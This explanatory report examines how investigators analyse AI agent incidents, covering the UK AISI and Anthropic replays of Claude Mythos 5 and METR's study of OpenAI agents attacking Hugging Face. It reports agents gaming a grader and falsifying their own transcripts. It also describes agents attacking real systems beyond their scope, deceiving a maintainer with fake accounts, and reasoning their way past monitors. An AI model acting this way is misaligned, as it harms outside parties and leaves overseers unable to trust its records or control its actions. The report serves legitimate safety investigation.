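Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of how much agents are used, such as the number of times people or companies ran one. If reported incidents double from 40 to 80 in a year while agent runs rise from 10 million to 40 million, the rate halves from four per million runs to two. Outsiders rarely know the number of runs. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* describes the 2025 AI Agent Index, from MIT's computer science laboratory, as the first real look at the scale of agent use.

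Attention also distorts the numerator. In the first week of September, the number of sites known to have hosted these agents' messages rose from none to more than ten. The agents had left the messages between May and July, so the number rose because more people were looking, not because the agents' behaviour changed that week. Duplicate entries can inflate a total further, as the OECD's three wiki entries would, while unlogged incidents inside a company make it too low.

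There is a way to estimate how much two collections have missed, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For an invented example with incidents, suppose that one collection holds 60, another holds 50, and 15 appear in both. The first collection therefore contains 15 of the second's 50, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is

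60 × 50 / 15 = 200.

Between them the collections hold 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both have missed another 105.

This works only if being in one collection doesn't change an incident's chance of being in the other. That is unlikely for AI incidents, because collections often rely on the same news stories. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, newspapers covered 200 of them, and both collections took all their cases from newspapers. If each picked independently from those 200, the expected overlap would be 60 × 50 / 200 = 15. The formula would again give 200, which is the number of incidents in the newspapers, and miss the other 800. If the collections had drawn independently from all 1,000, they would have shared only about three incidents, and the formula would have given about 1,000.

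Missing a match has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If different dates or names hid five of the 15 shared incidents, the overlap would appear to be ten and the estimate would rise to 300. This could easily happen, since the OECD has entries that date the same event to 2023 and 2024. Once someone has checked the matches by hand, an estimate from collections that draw on the same press coverage is best treated as a rough minimum. The method would be especially misleading for the September site lists, because the investigators had used many of the same clues and would be expected to find the same sites.

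### The data that would help, and the objections to sharing it

Researchers need usage figures to turn incident counts into rates. The most useful would be the number of agent runs in a given period, with internal and customer use counted separately, and the share of runs that a monitor covered. Without the share, a fall in incidents might only mean that the company was monitoring fewer runs.

METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation. Among other things, it asks that investigators get complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran. It also wants them to be able to run automated classifiers over training data to learn how often similar behaviour occurred there. This would give a better estimate of the rate than any public collection can, because investigators would see uneventful runs as well as bad ones.

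A case in Australia shows why outsiders may need an agent's logs to investigate an incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal exercise reached files on a government statistics portal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports a three-month delay before disclosure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had gained unauthorised access by getting around repeated refusals. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site seem to show its own code directing visitors to an address that required no login. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs. Outsiders can use the archive to check what the site allowed, but they would need the logs to establish what the agent tried and in what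 order.

Identifiers would help with the simpler problem of working out whose agent it was. If agents' web traffic had carried a label with the responsible company's name and contact details, DseWiki's moderator could have complained to OpenAI in early June. The company's network would have to add the label, rather than the model, because an agent that invents usernames could also invent a label. Even then, labels would identify only agents whose operators cooperated, so they would do little about criminals or an agent that had escaped onto someone else's machine.

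Privacy is the most serious objection to these methods. A customer's transcript may contain medical details, passwords or a company's unreleased plans, and removing the customer's name does not make it anonymous. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the September search found a public log in which agents had written one user's access key for a crime-statistics service. Publishing that log in full would have spread the key further. Identifiers tied to individual customers carry a similar risk, since websites could use them to track a person's agent across sites.

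The objection is much stronger for some data than for others. Totals of runs and incidents need not reveal anything about individual users. An identifier could name only the company and include a code for the run that only the company could trace to a customer. Transcripts of internal tests usually involve no customers, and the Hugging Face and wiki incidents both came from the developer's own work. Commercial secrecy and security are more relevant concerns for such transcripts. Wei and Heim accept that sharing details of security vulnerabilities is risky, but they consider sharing information about safety hazards critical to learning from them.

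Some information exists only in people's memories, such as an engineer's recollection of an agent that nearly escaped. Wei and Heim would collect it through a system modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. People in the industry have more reason to trust NASA with their reports because it does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. An equivalent for AI would probably collect reports of near misses that no database has recorded. Wei and Heim also want developers to give users a proper way to report harm, since some developers offer none and existing forms do not always include a question about what happened.

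## How can investigators tell an oversight failure from an alignment failure?

The right repair after an incident depends on what failed. In an oversight failure, people or systems that should have prevented, noticed or stopped the behaviour did not. An alignment failure occurs when the model's own learned dispositions lead it to pursue something its developer or user did not want. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to make this distinction about an incident in its own tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people have set for it.

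An incident can involve both failures, and finding one is not evidence against the other. At OpenAI, agents had learned unwanted habits, and the staff who saw a warning in June let the run continue.

Investigators also need to rule out simpler explanations. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old files and it deletes a colleague's archive. If the user wanted to hurt the colleague, this is misuse. If the agent misread the dates, this is incapacity, and a more capable model would have got it right. If nobody had said whose files the agent could delete, the instruction was ambiguous. If the agent could tell that the archive was off limits and deleted it anyway to finish sooner, this is an alignment failure. In any of these cases, there was also an oversight failure if the company had switched off the software that should have blocked the deletion.

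### Five questions for the investigator

Investigators can start with the instructions, which are the easiest thing to check. If the instructions prohibited an action and the model took it anyway, ambiguity is a poor explanation. If they didn't cover the action, ambiguity is possible, but only if a sensible reader might have thought the action acceptable. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute had not been sure that models with alignment training needed to be told. A stated limit can also have less effect as a long run goes on. When Anthropic reran its model Claude Mythos 5 with a reminder of the task's scope, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Investigators therefore need to know when the model last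 saw an instruction, as well as its wording.

Investigators can next check whether the model's record shows that it knew the limit. An agent that writes that a target is real and then attacks it is probably misaligned, while one that never saw any sign of the limit may not have known about it. But written reasoning may not show the real cause of an action. On 30 July, Anthropic described three incidents involving Claude models as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had decided that this reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. AISI had been more careful in August. According to Axios, it said it did not yet know when its agent had understood that its actions were real.

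Persistence and concealment make an innocent mistake less likely. Neither is conclusive, since developers train agents to persist at hard tasks and hacking exercises reward stealth. It also matters whom the agent deceived. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to mislead a software maintainer. AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the incidents it examined in September.

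The investigator then asks the people in charge whether there was an alert and who acted on it. The gap was in detection if there was no alert, and in the response if someone ignored one. AISI's agents were acting against real people from 25 July, but its general network monitoring didn't pick up unusual traffic until 28 July. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Evidence about alerts and responses can establish an oversight failure, but it doesn't explain why the model acted as it did.

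Finally, the investigator can replay the incident with one condition changed. If the behaviour stops once the instructions state the limit, ambiguity was probably a large part of the problem. If it continues, a learned disposition becomes more likely. Replays can mislead, though, because simulated tools may give unrealistic replies, and a model replayed from partway through may continue the misconduct just because it is already in the transcript.

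The model may also realise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that although Anthropic reports that this awareness shaped Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, it does little to estimate how the behaviour changed. Without knowing at least the direction of the effect, readers can't tell whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too high or too low.

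### The records an investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework for generating possible causes and matching each to the records that could test it. They draw on aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. Their framework has three categories:

- System factors are already in place when the agent starts work. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
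- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a badly defined task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but the other factors give rise to them, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood" has missed the underlying causes. The framework is less useful for oversight failures because none of its categories clearly covers staff who receive an alert and do nothing. The aviation scheme it draws on has a level for unsafe supervision, and AI investigators would benefit from adding it back.

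Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. Public information was enough to show that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. This missing evidence mattered most for the diagnosis, because the first would be incapacity and the second looks more like misalignment.

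To settle such questions, they want developers to keep three kinds of record:

- Activity logs should cover everything that went into and came out of the model and its surrounding software, including written reasoning and timestamps.
- System documentation should include the exact version and a log of changes. In severe cases, investigators should also get access to the model so that they can reconstruct the event.
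- Tool records should show what each tool allowed, what state it was in and what errors it returned.

Incident reports could contain redacted records, with the full versions available to investigators on request. But Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an investigator who arrived two months later might find nothing.

METR goes further in its July 2026 call for independent investigations, asking what motivated the model and how training produced that motive. The answers affect what to expect next. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task should have no reason to do so if the task becomes easy, but one that wants access for its own sake still would. Transcripts and replays can help identify a motive, but finding its origin requires training records, which developers rarely share.

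### AISI's replays

AISI accepts that it made mistakes of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. Staff had also given the models tasks with no apparent solution, which, according to Cyber Daily, pushed them towards more transgressive attempts. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

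Ten of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. When an agent's transcript gets too long, software has the model condense it into a summary and continue from there. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with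 no connection to the test. In some trials they let the model resume its task with simulated tools, and in others they asked it directly about the attack. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. A direct order usually stopped it even though facts about harm had barely affected its conduct, which suggests that clearer instructions in July might have helped. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing after the order could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. AISI also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so these are not rates of completed attacks.

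Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

AISI thinks Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it finish the task. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants, though many human developers' projects have one too. All the invalid arguments favoured continuing, and less capable Claude models made fewer of them, so AISI doubts that a lack of capability explains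 the mistake. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence than the direction of the arguments, because the maintainer was real and invalid arguments were therefore always more likely to support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

To find out whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, the institute then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an outside party that the model had no permission to attack.

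| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the outside party | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
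| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Why a model behaved as it did matters as much as how often it did so. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail, so its rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

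Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on the same day and, as Bot Mutiny reports, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether training or test awareness explains why later models behaved better. The two organisations shared and discussed findings during the work, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. Each also had a stake in the answer, since AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

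### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's September assessment covers four other incidents, all in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic initially disclosed three of the incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, after realising that its search had missed some transcripts. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

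It analysed the first three in depth, and reached a different diagnosis for each.

During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that the ambiguous task explains much of the model's behaviour, but deleting a real company's records without checking was still reckless.

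An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from this point, the model repeated this apparently good behaviour within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. When the model had permission to quit without penalty from the time its target disappeared, it abandoned the task in every replay.

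Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the run itself, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence was real. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, so inability is a poor explanation for the difference.

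Changing the evidence had little effect on the model's conduct either. When the model was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs of a real target made it more likely to write that the target might be real, with the share of replays rising from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still took actions outside its sandbox at about the same rate as before, around 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

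Anthropic calls the two recurring problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also tried to answer METR's question about training but found no single root cause. Its reinforcement learning runs contained examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on. This is some evidence against AISI's hypothesis that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions. AISI did not have the training records to test this, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of them. METR's agreement with Anthropic may help. It runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information.

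Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident also shows how much a replay's design can affect the result. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models attempted delivery in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. The tasks and the definitions of harm differed, so neither set of figures is wrong. But a company that promises a safer model could choose whichever test makes the improvement look larger, so outsiders should ask for results on both.

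### Better containment or better training?

Those who emphasise containment argue that a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack anyone there. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the tester. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if its partner's test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI likewise says test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

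The argument for training is that agents cannot be isolated outside a test, because a customer who asks one to book travel or repair a website has to give it internet access and real permissions. AISI makes this point about long tasks without human supervision, and Anthropic says Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. A commentary in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* calls for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models.

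Most people on both sides think one measure is not enough, and they disagree mainly about which to trust more. The case for containment is stronger in laboratory tests because containment does not depend on understanding the model, and nobody has yet explained why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Safety in products depends much more on training and on monitors that can block an action before it happens.

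It also matters whether models fail in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, an Anthropic paper for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, split a model's errors into bias, which pushes its answers the same wrong way each time, and variance, which scatters them. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

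A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose answers scatter evenly around the right one scores 1. The paper reports that incoherence rises as models reason for longer, and that larger models are not reliably less incoherent on hard tasks. It concludes that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

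Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that larger models were more coherent in most of the settings studied, and that the paper's technical sense of "incoherent" differs from the everyday one. Variance's share of the error can also rise while the total error falls, if bias shrinks faster than variance. Inconsistent answers to test questions are also weak evidence about what an agent will pursue over a day's work.

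The Claude cases include both consistent and unpredictable failures. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, and its mistakes all favoured finishing its task. Whether the research model stopped seems to have been largely a matter of luck. Unpredictable failures make a promised fix harder to check. If a model still misbehaved in 2 per cent of runs, an outsider who tried it 50 times would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and would need around 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

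### Which promise fits which diagnosis

If the limit was unclear or the task was impossible, the relevant promises are those about how people set up the work. Developers can state which systems are in scope, check that a task has a solution and give the agent a way to quit. In August, OpenAI promised to address the same weakness by training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

If containment failed, it matters whether internet access was left open by accident or on purpose, because the remedies differ. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's own incidents to a third party's misconfiguration, whereas AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Inspecting the network settings would have caught the misconfiguration, but AISI needed to change its policy. Anthropic says the institute no longer allows internet access by default. iTnews'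 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is also adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls.

An ignored alert calls for rules about who must act on it and how quickly, such as those OpenAI promised in August.

Biased reasoning is the most awkward diagnosis because it can defeat a safeguard that seems well suited to catching it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its targets were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have done so too. After this kind of incident, a promise to monitor reasoning is therefore worth much less than a promise to monitor actions.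 Outsiders who test a reasoning monitor should include transcripts in which the agent gives a plausible but false excuse.

To check a developer's promise to fix the bias through training, investigators need a test that the developer did not design. Anthropic has sensibly added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks, but a future model could pass by learning to recognise that kind of exercise.

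## What did independent investigators find in the Hugging Face incident, and what were they kept from seeing?

Outsiders who studied the Hugging Face incident had to rely on records, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic could replay the Claude incidents because they still had the models. METR and Redwood Research published the main outside study of the Hugging Face records on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR.

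OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July, and the investigators arrived that evening for a planned two days. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Following its usual policy, METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last one.

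### How complete were the records?

The investigators worked mostly from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators had far fewer transcripts at first. On their first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To learn what was missing, the investigators later drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It had said in early August that assembling a complete set would take substantially longer.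 It then produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

With the new collection, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent whose transcript they held. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be as low as about 95 per cent, but that is still far above the earlier 30 per cent. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board.

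The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the work had ended after the planned two days, METR would have published without knowing this.

### What were the agents after?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in early July. METR found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. It attributes roughly 95 per cent of the activity to the internal-only model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

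In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden code, called a flag. According to METR and Redwood's summary, the agents took less than four hours to find a way to work out the right flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the grading software would also inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of this effort, because agents hoped to find information about the grader on Hugging Face.

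To test this, the investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. These labels are rough because the two motives overlap and the investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail.

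As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using the inspection that the agents expected. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full credit, so much of their effort, including the attack, went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist. This suggests that telling models their work will be checked may not deter cheating, since many of these agents responded to the expected check by looking for ways to deceive it.

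The agents were also surprisingly willing to work for one another. One agent sent around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period under study, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Developers who test one agent at a time would not see this coordination.

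### Did they know, and did they tell anyone?

The agents often recognised that they were doing something their developer had not intended. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It then decided to continue. METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, but it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

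Ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset, and a third vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found and shared the exposed Hugging Face credentials, so its ethical limits were evidently inconsistent.

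Hardly any agents considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six genuine cases, at most about one transcript in 200, and none of those agents did so. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to report but did not look for one, and a few raised their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI could give agents an obvious way to report problems, which would be easy to test. But since so few considered reporting, a channel alone would probably not have produced many warnings.

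### The falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent of the collection, falsely record the results of an agent's actions. METR found only small and obvious trials of altering transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in the idea, and the reasoning METR saw about it always concerned the automated grader, not people.

Even small trials matter because transcripts are the main evidence in this kind of investigation. METR cannot rule out having missed subtler falsification. It argues that if agents had gone much further, there would probably be signs of intermediate attempts, and it found none. That is reasonable, but the model that did the searching also missed some falsified records that the investigators found by other means.

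METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but METR guesses that a grader would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. Someone with access to both sets of logs could settle the question by comparing them for the 96 runs. The answer affects OpenAI's promise to monitor its agents, because a monitor that reads a false record may not detect anything wrong.

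### What the investigators could not see

The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This prevented the kind of replay from which investigators learned so much about Claude. Nobody could test, for example, whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had told them the grader checked only the flag, or had allowed them to abandon an impossible task.

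The Decoder reports that METR would also like investigators to have ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In July, METR had listed all three as topics such an investigation could cover.

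The investigators also saw few records from the start of the period they were examining. The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records dated from 7 July or later. Only one transcript came from before the 6 July repair, and OpenAI told the investigators that the earlier messages no longer existed on the service after it. But OpenAI also reports that staff preserved the old system's storage, and OpenAI's chronology gives the exact time of a message from May. At least some of the earlier evidence therefore seems to survive, and an investigator with a wider remit could ask for it.

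The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July also fell outside the dates covered. The attack makes the evidence from earlier in the month less certain, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board significantly, but cannot rule it out.

One event within the permitted dates remains unexplained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but does not know what. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so this probably wasn't a deliberate response to it. The interruption may still have limited the damage, since activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining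 agents on 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they can ask about the gaps the report marks.

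METR also faced pressure from outside the contract. It admits it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

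Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out a small part of the attack, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked by hand where they could.

Some of the analysing model's mistakes were ordinary. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A more worrying mistake concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made it look like harmless diagnostics. The model's write-up didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another AI agent for a second review, which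 suggested that the first had perhaps exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR found no evidence that either reviewer was deliberately protecting the attacker. It had noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which is enough to explain this case. But METR accepts that it might not have noticed if Sol had lied. The second review made matters worse, which suggests that a second, similar AI reviewer is a poor check on the first. It would have been useful to have another developer's model read a random sample of the transcripts, and to have people read some of the same ones in full.

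This weakness affects some findings much more than others. The figure for the message board's size comes largely from matching patterns in text and reassembling files, so any bias in Sol should have little effect on it. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol recognising attacks, which is fairly easy. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the least reliable, because a lenient reader would tend to miss those cases. OpenAI's report also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers, but it was informed by METR's work, so it is only weak confirmation.

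### How the two reports differ

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not responsible for checking it, so the two reports are best read together. OpenAI's is much broader, and only it shows how the behaviour developed in training, what staff knew in May and June, and how they responded on 19 July. METR's is much better on the agents' goals, how they organised, and how few of them considered alerting anyone.

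OpenAI and METR differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that looked online for solutions to their tasks, while METR puts more weight on attempts to deceive the grader. Judging by the figures of 97 and 89, this seems to be partly a difference of emphasis, but it affects the fix. A developer that thinks agents are looking for answers will try to keep the answers out of reach. That would still leave agents trying to deceive the grader with a reason to attack the grading system.

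OpenAI also lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident. In METR's sequence of events, however, agents with impossible tasks had usually started looking for a way to cheat before they found the message board, and they found it through that search. The board made an existing problem much bigger.

The figures for impossible tasks seem inconsistent. 22 per cent of the tasks have never been solved by OpenAI's models, but METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. The unsolved share should be at least as large as the impossible share, since no model should be able to solve an impossible task. One possible explanation is that OpenAI did not check how models obtained their flags, and so counted tasks as solved even when a model had not used the intended flaw. If so, more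 of the tasks encouraged cheating than OpenAI's figure suggests.

### Oversight, alignment or both?

According to CyberScoop's summary of the technical report, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The joint evidence supports this, but outsiders have examined only one side of that evidence.

| Part of the incident | Diagnosis | Whose evidence |
|---|---|---|
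| Agents learn in training to cheat and to use forbidden routes | Both: the models acquired unwanted habits, and OpenAI's training rewarded some of them | OpenAI |
| Staff let the run continue on 27 June, and evaluations resume on 7 July | Oversight | OpenAI |
| Agents cheat and attack Hugging Face, although many recognise that this is out of scope | Alignment | OpenAI and METR |
| Nobody at OpenAI notices the attack while it is happening | Oversight | OpenAI |
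| Agents falsify their own records | Alignment | OpenAI and METR, which differ on how far it reached |
| Agents attack OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and responders begin stopping the runs hours after the alert | Both | OpenAI |

There is a strong case that this was an alignment failure. The agents were capable and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, which rules out incapacity and misuse. Ambiguous instructions explain little of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but METR reports that the prompt clearly told agents to use one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems.

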